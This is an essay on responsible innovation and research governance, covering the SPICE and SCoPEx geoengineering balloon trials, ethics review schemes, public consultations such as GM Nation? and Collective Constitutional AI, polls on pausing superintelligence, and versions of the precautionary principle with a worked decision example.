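Peter Davidson, an engineering consultant, had filed the patent application on 12 March 2010. It covered a balloon system for spreading particles in the stratosphere. Three days later he was a mentor at the workshop where EPSRC chose which geoengineering projects to fund, and the mentors recommended SPICE. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names two of the project's Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne, as co-applicants. Matt Watson, the volcanologist who led SPICE, did not hear of the application until September 2011.

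Accounts differ over who else knew. Davidson told Cressey, in *Canceled*, that EPSRC was well aware he might have intellectual property, and that he had stayed out of the workshop's discussions of SPICE. A team member also says, in The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, that the funders knew before they awarded the grant. But Tim Kruger, another mentor, told Cressey that he had not known about the application and was unhappy about it. EPSRC investigated and found no evidence that anyone had used their position to steer public money for their own benefit.

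The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012) contains Watson's reasons for cancelling. He said no international rules existed for such experiments, so even a harmless one felt premature to him, though many of his colleagues disagreed. The patent application had also caused him and others "significant discomfort". Both matters needed a long discussion, after which the results would have come too late to be much use to the rest of the project. Hunt put more weight on the stage gate, saying that EPSRC had not given permission and that "we've had enough of waiting". SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, attributes the cancellation to the patent.

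The panel probably deserves most of the credit for the delay. The ethics committees had approved the test and the team had planned it for October 2011, so without a stage gate the balloon would probably have flown that autumn. The cancellation is harder to attribute. The patent application had been public since June 2011, but hardly anyone had noticed. By Stilgoe's account, it came to light while the researchers were preparing answers to the awkward questions the panel had told them to expect. None of the five criteria mentioned patents, so the discovery was partly luck, but a team that has to explain itself to strangers is more likely to make such discoveries.

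Without the patent, the team might well have met the remaining conditions and flown the balloon in 2012. Pidgeon (2013) found that almost everyone in the public consultation was willing to let the trial proceed, although very few were comfortable with using the technology. The most likely explanation is therefore that the review delayed the test, and that the delay and the patent together ended it.

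Much of this history comes from people with a stake in the framework. Macnaghten, Owen and Stilgoe wrote the framework and took part in its best-known trial. Macnaghten chaired the panel, Owen helped EPSRC design the process, and Stilgoe worked with the team before writing the book. Hunt had no such stake, so his irritation is some of the better evidence that the stage gate delayed the work.

The project also lost fairly little by giving up the test. The rest of SPICE continued, and the engineers turned to flying kites to see how wind affects a long string. Other researchers could avoid similar trouble by describing their work differently. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) compares SPICE with E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation from about the same time. E-PEACE's results were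 clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers presented it as climate science, and it attracted less attention.

### What ethics boards leave out

Most of the campaigners and scientists Stilgoe and colleagues interviewed about the balloon agreed that it was harmless but still needed more discussion. "The purpose was the problem", one of them said. That objection falls largely outside the job of a university ethics committee, which is to protect the people and animals involved in the research.

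The Common Rule, the US federal regulation for research on human subjects, requires review boards to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. But under section 46.111, boards should not count among those risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. There is a good argument for this, because a board that could refuse a study over what people might do with the findings could also block research whose conclusions its members disliked. But it also means that a board may spend weeks on the consent form for a study of political persuasion by AI and have no authority to consider what a government might do with a more persuasive AI. If the researchers are only training a model on public data, the board may never see the project.

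Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Michael Bernstein and colleagues describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review: Ethics Reflection as a Precondition to Research Funding* (2021). Researchers applying for grants from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI had to write a short statement about the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. A panel from several disciplines read the statements and could comment and ask for changes. The institute released the money only after the researchers completed the process.

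The panel considered 41 proposals that year. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups and misuse of the results. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

These answers are encouraging, but they come from a small group. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 58 per cent runs from 37 to 77, which implies about 26 respondents. They were also judging their own conduct, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new dataset to an extra paragraph. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had skipped the review, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The survey is better evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review than that it prevents harm. Their tolerance matters because universities are unlikely to keep a process that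 their researchers hate.

### Ethics in the laboratory and on the page

A funder reviews a project at one point, but researchers make decisions every day. Erik Fisher, a policy scholar at Arizona State University, wanted to influence those daily decisions. He tried his method in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado in the mid-2000s. From 2009 he ran a larger study, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories in several countries, usually for around twelve weeks each.

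The students attended meetings, watched experiments and regularly asked a researcher four questions about a decision: what the opportunity or problem was, what considerations bore on it, what the alternatives were, and what the outcomes might be. A chemist choosing a solvent might start with cost and purity, then consider how the laboratory would dispose of it. Fisher and his colleagues reported changes to safety practices, materials and experimental plans, and found that the conversations sometimes also gave researchers new scientific ideas.

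The evidence has similar weaknesses to Stanford's. The laboratories had agreed to take part, and the people who reported the changes had often tried to bring them about. The changes also tended to be small, as one would expect when a visitor talks to a junior researcher about next week's experiment. Neither can usually decide whether the laboratory should be working on the technology.

Someone in this position inside an AI project also has divided loyalties. In a review of recent work for the Bassetti Foundation, which promotes responsible innovation, Hankins describes Dafna Burema's article about her time as an in-house AI ethicist. She had to work with, study and evaluate the same people, with unclear objectives. Hankins also describes a study by Andrés Domínguez Hernández and Richard Owen, who worked with data scientists building tools to detect misinformation. They asked how a critic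 on the team could avoid lending respectability to a project that goes ahead unchanged.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society. Thousands of researchers had to write about these issues, many for the first time. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the statements from the accepted papers and concluded in 2022 that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

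In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which asked authors, among many other things, whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. The checklist takes less effort and thought to complete than the statement did. The organisers also arranged for ethics reviewers to examine papers that other reviewers had flagged. Both the statement and the checklist came late, because researchers have usually finished the work by the time they write a conference paper. They can still change what they publish, which matters if they were about to release a dangerous tool, but they can hardly change what they set out to make.

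### Whether the project should exist

The main criticism of responsible innovation is that it improves projects but seldom leads anyone to ask whether they should exist. Stevienna de Saille and Fabien Medvecky made a version of this argument in *Innovation for a Steady State* (2016). They thought European policy was based on the assumption that economic growth required more innovation, and they proposed "responsible stagnation" for cases where it would be better to hold back. Von Schomberg's definition gives their argument some support, because its reference to "marketable products" suggests that there will be products.

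Defenders can reply that the 2013 framework already allows for stopping. It lists moratoriums among the ways of being responsive, and its questions include why researchers are doing the work and what the alternatives are. The SPICE team went through the process and cancelled its experiment.

This is a good answer to the charge that the framework rules out stopping, but it is less convincing about what happens in practice. The SPICE panel asked the team to explain its purpose, describe the possible effects and find out what people thought, which a competent team could do for almost any project. No criterion required the purpose to be good. The team could have met all five criteria without answering the objection that nobody should ever control the world's sunlight. The panel may have been right to leave that objection aside, since a water test is a small step and research might show that the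 full-scale technology is a bad idea. But a review of this kind needs somebody with the authority to reject a project regardless of how much further work the team does.

Batya Friedman, an American computer scientist, thinks any serious analysis must be able to conclude that a technology should not be built. She is a pioneer of value sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account while designing technology. In a talk at the University of Waterloo, reported by the Canadian technology organisation Communitech, she said that responsible innovation should include deciding whether to explore a technology further or "back off", and that engineers should learn to have "the courage not to build".

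She proposed judging a technology by its structure, its scale and how long its effects last. Nuclear waste is deadly in small amounts and stays dangerous for thousands of years, so in her view nobody should build technologies that produce it. Plastics also last, but she would reserve them for uses, such as medicine, where no substitute works. She called the current expansion of AI computing "irresponsible engineering" because of the minerals, electricity and water it consumes.

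Friedman's examples suggest that structure, scale and time are not enough to decide whether a technology should be built. She makes an exception for plastics because some of their uses have no substitute, and a supporter of nuclear power would argue that it deserves the same exception because the alternative in many places has been coal. An analysis that can end in refusal therefore has to compare the technology with what people would use instead, and someone must be able to refuse. Carl Tutton, a doctoral student at the talk, said that design engineers often tell him how hard it is to say no to employers and clients. Friedman answered that they should imagine better alternatives, which is good advice only if the employer is willing to listen.

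### Responsible innovation in AI since 2025

Most of the recent evidence suggests that companies and governments are doing less of this. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a study for a publicly funded British research programme, reports that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter (now X) have disbanded teams working on responsible AI since the race to sell generative AI began. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. The same month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed unfair bias from its remit.

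Inglesant (2025), in *Responsible AI*, compares the AI boom to a steamroller going over responsible innovation. He notes that more than 60 countries endorsed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit that February, but the United States and Britain did not. Inglesant teaches responsible innovation, and his article is an opinion piece. Refusing to sign a statement is also weak evidence of what a government does. The team closures are stronger evidence because people lost their jobs or authority, although a company can also spread such staff among its product teams. Robbins finds that responsible innovation had never reached far into corporate decisions. He notes that ISO 56002, the international guidance standard for managing innovation in companies, does not mention ethics.

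There is some evidence on the other side. The programme behind Tollon and Vallor's study has £15.9 million to spend by 2028, so at least one government is still paying for research on the subject. Anthropic's 2026 decision to let in METR's researchers also fits the framework as a kind of anticipation, and its decision that year to delay training its next model fits as responsiveness. But Anthropic set the terms of both, and neither gave the people the next model will affect a say in whether the company should build it.

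## Consulting the people who would be affected

A team building an AI agent to negotiate rents for landlords might consult tenants for three reasons. The agent will affect tenants' rent, so they arguably have a right to a say in it. They also know things the builders don't, such as how landlords treat someone who complains. And if tenants accept the agent, landlords will have less trouble introducing it. The political scientist Daniel Fiorino drew much the same distinction in *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990), calling the reasons normative, substantive and instrumental.

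Organisers often give all of these reasons at once, although they require different methods. If tenants have a right to a say, the builders should use a method that gives tenants equal influence, such as a vote or an assembly drawn by lot. Someone with power over the project then has to act on the result. The consultation succeeds if tenants had a fair chance to change the decision, even if they chose badly.

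Consulting people for their knowledge succeeds if the builders learn something true that they can use, so they should look for the people who know most, even if those people are unrepresentative. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists tested a treatment on sheep in fenced plots. The sociologist Brian Wynne reported that local farmers had warned them that sheep used to open hills would lose condition behind fences and spoil the results. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for that reason. A few farmers were enough to identify the problem, which a national survey would probably have missed.

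Builders who mainly want acceptance should negotiate with people who could obstruct the project, such as a tenants' union, and then see whether they cooperate. This test is the easiest to pass dishonestly, because people also cooperate when nobody has told them about a danger.

### Whom to ask, and what they may answer

The usual view is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if this includes everyone a decision might affect, it includes nearly everybody in the world. A frontier model could in fact affect almost that many people. No company can hold a world referendum, so organisers have to choose between consulting a broad sample, which gives each group little influence, and consulting the groups with the most to lose, which somebody must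 first identify.

Sarah Chander, a digital rights campaigner, would first consult the groups most exposed to harm. In SUPERRR's *No to progress at any cost*, she argues that technologies for policing, mass surveillance and border control inherently harm migrants, disabled people and other marginalized groups. She claims a right to "review, revoke and refuse" these technologies. A representative sample of the public would contain few undocumented migrants, and the majority could outvote them. But if every group at risk had a veto, one group could block a technology that another badly needed.

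Vetoes are easier to arrange when a technology affects a particular place. Finnish law lets a municipality refuse a nuclear facility on its land. The councillors of Eurajoki accepted a permanent store for spent fuel, and their consent carried weight because they could have refused. A model that anyone can use online has no host town, so a developer who wants similar consent has to decide who could give it.

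The organisers should also decide in advance who must respond to the result, and by when. Otherwise participants may reject a technology without anyone having to consider their decision.

### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, the British government held a public debate, GM Nation?, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Malcolm Grant, who chaired its steering board, wanted something better than ordinary consultation, which he describes in the Open University's *The GM Nation review* as "a sort of instruction and half-listen exercise". The government was supposed to take what it heard into account.

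Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* describes the format of the debate. Workshops, mostly of people not actively involved in the issue, shaped the questions. Six regional meetings then prompted somewhere between 400 and 700 local ones, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. As a check on these volunteers, the organisers recruited ten small groups that excluded anyone with much knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, about two weeks apart. The debate had a budget of £500,000, and the government reviewed the science and the economics separately.

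The final report found general unease, little support for growing GM crops soon, and widespread mistrust of the government and multinational companies. Just over half of the people in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. People in the small groups also opposed growing them soon, but preferred delaying the technology to giving it up. As they learned more, they became more convinced of the possible medical benefits but also more worried about the risks.

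According to Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*, the trade body for GM companies disputed that the forms reflected public opinion, claiming that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of them. Grant rejected the accusation, and the trade body's chairman had sat on the steering board without recording any dissent. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend questioned in *Nature* whether the small groups could show that the volunteers were typical.

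The debate's independent evaluators provided a better check by commissioning a survey from the polling company MORI. Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the sample as 1,363 people, chosen to match the national population and interviewed at home. Of these, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and about two in five did neither, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). But 85 per cent thought too little was known about its long-term effects on health.

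The gap between the survey and the forms could have arisen without an organised campaign. If 36 per cent of the public are opponents, and each is twice as likely as anybody else to send in a form, they will send 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.64), or 53 per cent, of the forms. This comparison is rough, since opposing GM food is a milder position than wanting nobody ever to grow the crops. Still, when fewer than one person in a thousand takes part, modest differences in motivation can produce a majority. The finding that people wanted to wait is better supported, because it appeared in both the open meetings and the small groups, and the survey answers on health are consistent with it.

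Many participants suspected that the government had already made up its mind and that the debate was "only a camouflage", according to Enviweb's *British Public Says 'No' to GMO Crops*. In March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced that there was no scientific case for a blanket ban. She approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape that had been tested. Her decisions followed the results of farm trials, in which the beet and rape were worse for wildlife than conventional varieties and the maize was better. Three weeks later Bayer withdrew the maize, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

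The people who answered "never" lost the argument but got much of what they wanted, because British farmers did not go on to grow GM crops commercially. The debate may have encouraged Beckett to impose conditions, but supermarkets were already avoiding GM ingredients, so farmers would have had few buyers anyway. GM Nation? only partly respected people's right to a say. It was open to everyone and let them reject GM crops, but there was no agreement on how the debate would affect the government's decision. This made participants more cynical, so the debate also did little for acceptance.

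### The balloon at Kiruna

Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was similar to the SPICE balloon, except that its researchers eventually meant to release reflective particles into the stratosphere and study how they behaved. They first planned to test the equipment in June 2021, without any particles, from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the project, called this a fairly standard flight, one of hundreds of stratospheric balloon flights a year. It chose Sweden for practical reasons, including a launch company that was free that summer and landing sites where very few people lived. It promised not to fly unless an independent advisory committee recommended it.

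Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and north-west Russia. In February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups demanded that the committee and the launch company cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* sets out two objections: that dimming sunlight could have catastrophic consequences, and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. Harvard could have addressed the second objection by consulting them, but no change to the flight would have addressed the first, because the Council saw no acceptable reason for the project "in Sweden or elsewhere" (Saami Council, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*).

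The researchers had planned to consult the public only when they were ready to release particles. At the end of March, Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation decided not to fly that year. The advisory committee recommended suspending any flight in Sweden until it had heard from the public there, including indigenous people, and the researchers agreed. The Harvard Crimson reported that one of them, David Keith, said the group was considering moving the test to the United States. Harvard ended SCoPEx in March 2024 without flying the balloon.

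The Council's protest almost certainly stopped the 2021 flight. Its role in the project's cancellation is less clear, because by then three years had passed, Keith had left for the University of Chicago, and Frank Keutsch, who led the project, said he wanted to move on to other research. The delay probably made the project easier to give up.

It is also unclear whose consent Harvard needed. The test would have affected hardly anyone, but the full technology would affect everyone, including people in hot countries who might want it and whom nobody had asked either. The Saami could appeal to the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, under which governments should seek their free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. A poll would have served them badly, because an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 of Sweden's roughly ten million people are Saami, so a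 representative sample of 1,000 Swedes would include only two to four of them. They had influence because they had an organisation that could object and Harvard had set up a committee that was willing to listen.

Less scrupulous builders can skip consultation. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without consulting anybody. If regulators leave consultation to the builders, it will mainly restrain those already inclined to be careful.

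### Letting the public write a chatbot's rules

AI companies have consulted the public mostly about how their models should behave. In the best-known experiment, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a set of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Participants voted on proposed principles and could add their own, casting more than 38,000 votes on over 1,100 statements. The software, Polis, grouped people who voted alike, so the researchers could find statements with support across the groups.

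The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, turned the popular ones into a constitution, and trained a model on it. Saffron Huang and colleagues described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's, and the public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people than Anthropic did. The model showed less social bias than a comparable one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

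This is good evidence that a company can turn public input into a working model without making it less capable. It is weaker as a way for people to exercise their rights, because all the participants were American, the researchers decided which statements to merge or drop, and Anthropic could ignore the result. Anthropic did adopt one principle, on disability, for the Claude 3 models in 2024. But its own staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

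OpenAI has done something similar. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contentious requests, and had compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages and declined to change others. The consultation reached beyond one country and participants received a response, but OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which views to adopt.

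Neither exercise let anyone decide whether the company should build the model. A participant in Anthropic's experiment could have proposed that there should be no chatbot, but the researchers could hardly have used that proposal to train one. In Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz complains that people discuss how to be careful with highly capable AI but never get the chance to say that they don't need it.

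### Asking whether to build superintelligence

Pollsters do ask that question, but many of them work for organisations with a view on the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), also worries about advanced AI. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a bill from two progressive politicians, and Common Dreams reported the result. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes a university survey. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) each report a poll about pausing AI, the second conducted for Politico.

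| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Do you support a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations? | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable, 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
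| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 2,519 US adults | "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 26.5% agree, 49.5% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Safety standards, or a temporary ban on more powerful AI? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
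| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 US likely voters | Support for a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |

The table quotes the university survey's statement in full and shortens the other questions.

The answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for the same temporary ban was 21 per cent when the alternative was safety standards and 63 per cent when it was no regulation. Politico's respondents could choose only between pausing and continuing. A Quinnipiac University poll in autumn 2026 also offered slowing down, and 47 per cent chose that while 30 per cent wanted a pause, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة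 على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Many people who tell a pollster to pause AI may therefore want more caution and be choosing the strongest option they are given.

Bryson Gillette's question comes closest to asking whether the technology should exist at all. Respondents first read that superhuman AI means systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The 30 per cent who answered "never" want relinquishment, while the 34 per cent who would wait for proof of safety want a moratorium. A campaigner could add the two groups together to get a majority, but it would split if superhuman AI were proven safe. The Data for Progress question has the same problem, because voters who wanted only a pause had to accept or reject a permanent ban along with it.

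Eom and colleagues, by contrast, told respondents that AI includes self-driving cars and applications that recommend films. Someone could easily think it acceptable to create those but wrong to create superintelligence, so the finding that 49.5 per cent disagreed does not contradict the other polls.

People who know more about AI aren't necessarily keener to build it. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 79 per cent of those who knew most about what AI can already do thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew least. But people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were unusually willing to support unrestricted development. An organiser who wants to consult an informed public would get different answers from these two groups.

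None of these polls is binding. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, would keep a prohibition in place until there is "strong public buy-in", among other conditions, but that phrase doesn't specify which poll question would measure it. Legislators could decide on the public's behalf. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill in Congress that Data for Progress asked about, which would ban superintelligence outright. That would give voters a say over whether a model exists, but only through their representatives and only in one country.

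### Consulting after the decision

Critics have long suspected that organisations consult people to make a settled decision look fair. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that when participants gain no power, the people in charge can claim to have considered every side while changing nothing. An AI company could similarly cite a consultation about how a model should behave as evidence that the public agreed to its being built. People who think nobody should build the model add to the number consulted if they take part, but if they stay away, others write the rules without them.

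A narrow consultation isn't always a sham. A builder that says plainly it has decided to build a model and wants help with the rules misleads nobody, and disabled users may get a better model as a result. A consultation is also genuine when the builder asks before committing and gives someone the power to act on a refusal. SCoPEx partly met these conditions, because its researchers had promised not to fly without the committee's recommendation. But they had already chosen the site and the month, and the Saami had to write in uninvited.

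Before a consultation starts, a reviewer can ask the builder to write down which result would make it stop the project, and who would give the order. A builder that can't name such a result may still learn a lot from the public about how to build its agent, but it should not claim afterwards that the public agreed to have it built.

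## Choosing a rule for deciding under uncertainty: the precautionary principle

A builder that promises to stop if a review goes badly needs a way to decide what counts as a bad result. Reviewers can seldom prove that a proposed agent will cause a disaster, or that it won't, so they need a rule for acting on incomplete evidence. The best-known such rules are the versions of the precautionary principle. Part of their appeal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that people have often ignored early warnings, as they did with leaded petrol, and suffered damage they could have avoided.

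### Rio and Wingspread

The most widely quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It bars governments from using a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened a meeting of 32 scientists, scholars, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where they agreed on a stricter version of the precautionary principle. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and said the activity's proponent, "rather than the public", should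 bear the burden of proof. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the full statement.

Suppose a government wants to limit what a factory puts into a river. Under Rio, the government has to make a case for the limit, but the factory's owner can't defeat it just by pointing out that the science is unfinished. Wingspread moves the burden of proof to the owner, who has to make a case for the factory. People often treat the two versions of the principle as the same. Robbins, for example, attributes the reversed burden of proof to Rio, although Principle 15 doesn't mention it.

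How strict Wingspread is in practice depends on what the owner has to prove. Nobody can prove that a factory will never harm anyone, so demanding such proof would amount to a ban. A demand for good results from standard tests might be easy to meet.

Every version has three parts: a kind of harm, an amount of evidence that triggers action, and a remedy. Daniel Steel compares them to the legs of a tripod in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The table shows the Rio and Wingspread versions and two that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished.

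| Version | Harm | Evidence that triggers action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, even without full certainty | Cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causes and effects are unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Best available technology | Substantial harm | An uncertain possibility, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | The safest technology available |
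| Prohibitory | Substantial harm | The same | A ban |

Two people can therefore both appeal to precaution and want different things. Someone who relies on Rio might ask for a safety review of a new agent, while someone who relies on the prohibitory version opposes building it until its supporters show that it is safe.

### When every option is risky

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known attack on the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He accepts weak versions such as the Rio Declaration's, but thinks no reasonable person would dispute them. They can still be useful, because some people do demand certainty before acting. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain.

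Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the principle, under which governments must regulate any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. The more usual complaint is that the rule is too cautious.

Precautions can create risks of their own. A ban on asbestos may lead manufacturers to use substitutes that can also cause cancer. Testing new medicines for longer protects patients from bad drugs, but some people will die waiting for good ones. When the US government considered cutting the arsenic limit in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, estimates of how many lives this would save each year ranged from 5 to 112. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some water companies, and that their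 customers would dig private wells containing even more arsenic.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They notice losses more than missed gains and tend to assume that nature is safe and new technology is not.

This is a serious problem for the strong version, but the Wingspread statement is milder. It calls for precautionary measures, which need not be bans, and for examining all the alternatives. Sunstein replies that many of the principle's most enthusiastic supporters want the strong version.

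One common defence is to ignore risks below some minimum level of evidence. Steel points out that this fails whenever the dangers of the precaution also meet that minimum. Another defence is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the harms of a ban matter less than the harms of the technology. Steel rejects this too, because a government that imposes a ban is also acting and is responsible for the results. The defence works better for a company deciding about its own project. If the company never builds an agent, it hasn't done anything to the people the agent might have helped, although they may still have reason to wish it had.

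### Build, review or never build

An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision depends on the rule. A company proposes an agent that would bring benefits worth 150 if all goes well, but has a 1 per cent chance of instead causing a catastrophe costing 10,000. A review would cost 20 and cut that chance to 0.4 per cent. The company can build now, review first or never build.

The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Building now has an expected value of 0.99 × 150 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 48.5. Reviewing first has an expected value of 0.996 × 150 − 0.004 × 10,000 − 20 = 89.4.

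| | Build now | Review first | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result if all goes well | 150 | 130 | 0 |
| Worst possible result | −10,000 | −10,020 | 0 |
| Expected value | 48.5 | 89.4 | 0 |
| Expected value if catastrophe costs 100,000 | −851.5 | −270.6 | 0 |
| Expected value if the review leaves the risk unchanged | 48.5 | 28.5 | 0 |

A company that goes by expected value will review first. One that follows the worst-case rule, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, will never build. Oddly, if never building were ruled out, the worst-case rule would favour building at once over reviewing first, because −10,000 is slightly better than −10,020. The rule ignores how likely the worst result is, so it gives no weight to the review making a catastrophe less likely.

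Suppose three members of the company's board disagree. Alice follows the worst-case rule and votes never to build. Ben votes the same way, but he goes by expected value and puts the loss from a catastrophe at 100,000. A better review could change Ben's vote if it cut the chance of catastrophe below about 0.13 per cent, but it would have to remove the chance altogether to change Alice's. Carol wants to build at once. She uses the same rule as Ben and accepts the figure of 10,000, but she doubts that the review will reduce the risk. If she is right, reviewing first is worth only 28.5.

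Ben and Carol disagree about numbers, so evidence about catastrophes and reviews could lead them to agree. Alice and Ben vote the same way but disagree about the rule. To find out which kind of disagreement he has, a chairman can ask each member what figure would change their vote.

To be worth doing, the review has to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points, since each point is worth 101.5. That is a modest requirement, but a review could fail to meet it. If its chance of preventing the harm were only 0.12, the figure calculated earlier from the chain of foresight, decision and holding, it would cut the risk by 0.12 points, and Carol would be right to skip it.

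Ordinary caution falls somewhere between Alice's rule and a comparison of expected losses, and it is much less demanding than the rule. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is only $19.80. A board that felt this way about catastrophes could count them as worse than their stated figures. It would still review first unless it counted this catastrophe as worse than about 32,000, more than three times the stated figure.

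### When to plan for the worst

Decision theorists call Alice's rule maximin. It would be a terrible rule for daily life, since the worst result of crossing a road is death. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended it only for special cases. He illustrates its appeal with a choice between two gambles. In one you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble looks much more sensible.

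Gardiner took three conditions for using the rule from John Rawls, the American political philosopher, and added a fourth:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The person choosing cares little about what they might gain by taking the risk.
- The risky options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.
- The threat is realistic.

Gardiner thought climate change met these conditions. The company's agent doesn't meet them, because the board has a probability of 1 per cent and presumably cares about the benefits. Alice would need another reason for her vote. Hans Jonas, who thought people should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones, would be more sympathetic to her.

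Critics reply that the rule is of very little use under these conditions. If a precaution has few drawbacks and is certain to prevent a disaster, hardly anyone needs a principle to choose it. Steel adds that several rules give the same answer in such easy cases, so we can't use those cases to decide which rule to follow in harder ones.

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the result you get and the best you could have got. Suppose that allowing a technology could gain a country $2 billion a year or lose it $10 million, and that a ban would change nothing. Under maximin, which compares only the worst outcome of each option, the country should ban the technology to avoid losing $10 million. Under minimax regret it should allow the technology, because a ban could mean missing $2 billion, while allowing it could lose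 only $10 million. Writers have used both rules to interpret precaution.

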